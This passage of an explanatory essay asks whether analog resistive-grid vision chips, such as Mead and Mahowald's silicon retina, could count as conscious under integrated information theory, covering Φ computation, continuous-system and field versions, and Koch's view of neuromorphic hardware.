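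The scrambled network shows that the result depends on how a network's units are connected. But the model matches the structure of an experience to the structure of a network, which can't establish that the network has an experience. Haun and Tononi chose a row because it was easier to compute, and they did not calculate Φ for it. Their row has the structure of extended space, although a long row has hardly any Φ by Aaronson's estimate. This makes his question about the rope harder to dismiss.

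Evidence from the brain is suggestive. Much of the visual cortex is grid-like, and damage to part of it can remove the corresponding region of visual space. Tononi and Boly also describe an experiment in which two nearby spots flashed together repeatedly to strengthen the connections between the neurons that respond to them. People then saw two other spots as closer together. IIT predicts that changing connections can alter experience even if activity stays the same, but in this experiment activity was only presumed to be unchanged.

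Integrated information theory distinguishes a grid from a map, in which each unit stands for a place but has no lateral connections. The early silicon retina contains a grid, while an event camera is a map because its pixels work independently.

### The resistive grid as a candidate

A resistor passes current equally well in both directions, so neighbouring nodes affect each other reciprocally, as the argument about space requires. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) explains that spatial relations are symmetrical, whereas Tononi and his colleagues link chains of one-way connections to the feeling of time passing. Mead and Mahowald's hexagonal grid is also hard to divide in half. A straight cut through the middle of its 48 by 48 nodes would sever 95 resistive connections.

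Under the theory, however, only part of the chip would qualify as conscious. The grid in the 1988 retina has only one-way links with the photoreceptors and the amplifiers that detect contrast, so both would lie outside any conscious system, leaving only the grid, which averages signals. In Mahowald's feedback retina, the receptors might also belong to the system.

A passive grid's state also affects its later state only briefly. Suppose one node's voltage is raised slightly in a row with a space constant of 5 nodes and the component values used earlier. After 0.01 microseconds, 95% of the rise is still at that node and about 2% is at each neighbour. After 0.4 microseconds, 30% is at the node and 21% at each neighbour. After 50 microseconds, only about 0.02% remains at any of the three, and the inputs determine the voltages almost entirely. Under IIT, the relevant time step is the one at which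 a system is most integrated, which here would probably be less than a microsecond. Tononi and Boly's illustrative figure for the brain is 30 milliseconds.

In IIT, a connection matters for what it would do if the units' states changed, so an idle system can be conscious as long as it is able to respond. The grid therefore still matters when an evenly lit scene leaves no current flowing sideways, because the resistors still connect the nodes. Under a theory based on brain rhythms or field patterns, very little in the same chip would be relevant to consciousness.

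It is less clear whether the nodes can be units. IIT assumes the physical world consists of a finite number of smallest units that change in discrete steps. From the viewpoint of a conscious system, each of its units is in one of two states. Node voltages vary smoothly, so someone applying the theory must choose a threshold for calling each node on or off.

Averaging is a weak way of connecting units. Suppose a node turns on when at least three of five nodes, itself and its four neighbours, are on. If all states are equally likely, as IIT assumes for its calculations, switching one neighbour changes the result only when the other four nodes are split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. An XOR gate's output changes every time one input changes. A longer space constant connects more nodes but reduces the effect of each. In a majority vote over 81 nodes, about as many as lie within five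 spacings on a square grid, switching one node changes the result only about 9% of the time. Tononi and Boly, however, want units that affect each other strongly and selectively, through dense connections.

Near-linearity doesn't rule out integration in the grid, since Aaronson's polynomial system is linear in its own arithmetic, but it complicates the choice of units. The voltages in a linear grid are a sum of striped patterns, each of which fades independently, so there is no integration if the patterns are the units, but there is some if the nodes are. Under IIT, the description with the most integration takes precedence, but its units must be ones that an experimenter can observe and manipulate. Nodes are the natural choice, although a finer division into transistors might have more integration and so exclude them.

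Nobody could settle this by calculating Φ for the whole chip, because its 2,304 nodes would have about 10⁶⁹³ possible states even if each node had only two. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system.

Researchers who study the brain use simpler measures in place of Φ. In one test, they send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. In a conscious person the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in dreamless sleep it stays local and looks much the same everywhere. A pulse in a passive grid always produces the second kind of response, a smooth bump that fades within a few space constants. This test, which was inspired by IIT, would therefore class the grid with an unconscious brain, even if the grid's Φ were large. Barrett and colleagues note that such tests support a weaker version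 of IIT equally well. In that version, researchers look for measures that track consciousness in particular experiments and make no claim about chips.

### Continuous systems and fields

In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019), Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argue that the version of Φ then current was not well defined for general physical systems and depended on arbitrary choices. One problem is that there is more than one way to treat the values of a continuous quantity as equally likely, whereas doing so is easy for the two settings of a switch.

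A grid of subthreshold transistors illustrates the difficulty because its currents depend exponentially on its voltages. Suppose the current at a node can vary by a factor of 1,000. If every voltage in the range is equally likely, the current is below about a thirtieth of its maximum half the time. If every current is equally likely, it is below that level only about 3% of the time. Both descriptions fit the same node but can lead to different values of Φ, and nothing in the circuit makes one of them correct.

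Other measures avoid the problem by using the states a system actually occupies, weighted by how often it occupies them. They work for continuous voltages, so an engineer could apply them to recordings from a chip. But Barrett and Mediano warn that these measures behave very differently from one another even on small networks, so none can serve as a reliable approximation to Φ. They also depend on the chip's past input. A grid exposed only to blank walls would get a different score from an identical one exposed to street scenes, whereas the standard IIT measure depends on what the hardware could do.

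In the earlier paper *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, Barrett argues that information can be intrinsic only to things that are fundamental in physics, since at any other level an observer has chosen how to describe the system. Modern physics treats continuous fields as fundamental, so he suggests that consciousness arises from integrated information in fields, and that the electromagnetic field is the likely candidate in the brain. This version of the theory would need a measure of the information in a field's shape. In 2026 Barrett, Anil Seth and colleagues still listed a reformulation in terms of fields as something IIT needs.

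For a vision chip, the field version of integrated information theory would examine the electric field inside the silicon instead of the node voltages. The standard theory and the field version could give different results for the same grid, because its node voltages depend on one another while the fields around its wires are nearly separate. The field version lacks a working measure, so it cannot yet be used to assess the grid. It also conflicts directly with Tononi and Boly's assumption of discrete units.

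### Koch's view and the role of volume conduction

Christof Koch helped design the resistive networks that estimate motion and the chip with resistive fuses, and he co-wrote the 2011 study of ephaptic coupling in rat cortex. He is also one of IIT's best-known supporters. In *Consciousness* (2014), he and Tononi argued that digital computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". They have also claimed that a neuromorphic device with connectivity and dynamics similar to the brain's would be conscious.

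Koch's case for neuromorphic hardware depends on its physical parts affecting one another as neurons do, not on electric fields. A passive resistive grid doesn't meet that standard because it has no spikes, no long-range connections and no activity of its own. It could at most be one component of a device that does.

Under IIT, whether a resistive grid qualifies would depend on how its nodes affect one another, not on how closely it resembles the fluid between neurons. Suppose an engineer replaced every resistor with a pair of one-way amplifiers that produced the same effects between nodes. Current would no longer spread passively through the grid, but the table of probabilities for the nodes would stay the same, so the result would too if the nodes are the units. Even for the three-dimensional lattice that best reproduces voltages in tissue, accuracy would not help it qualify if the elements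 attached to it hardly responded.

The same standard applies to the brain's own fields. Tononi and Boly point out that a change in the timing of a neuron's spikes does not alter experience if the unit stays in the same overall state. Natural fields seem able to shift spikes by a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and with a time step of 30 milliseconds, many of these shifts would make no difference. Fields would matter if they changed a unit's state, as they may when they carry a wave through the hippocampus. The grid that Haun and Tononi propose as the basis of felt space is a different structure, made of the lateral connections between cortical neurons.
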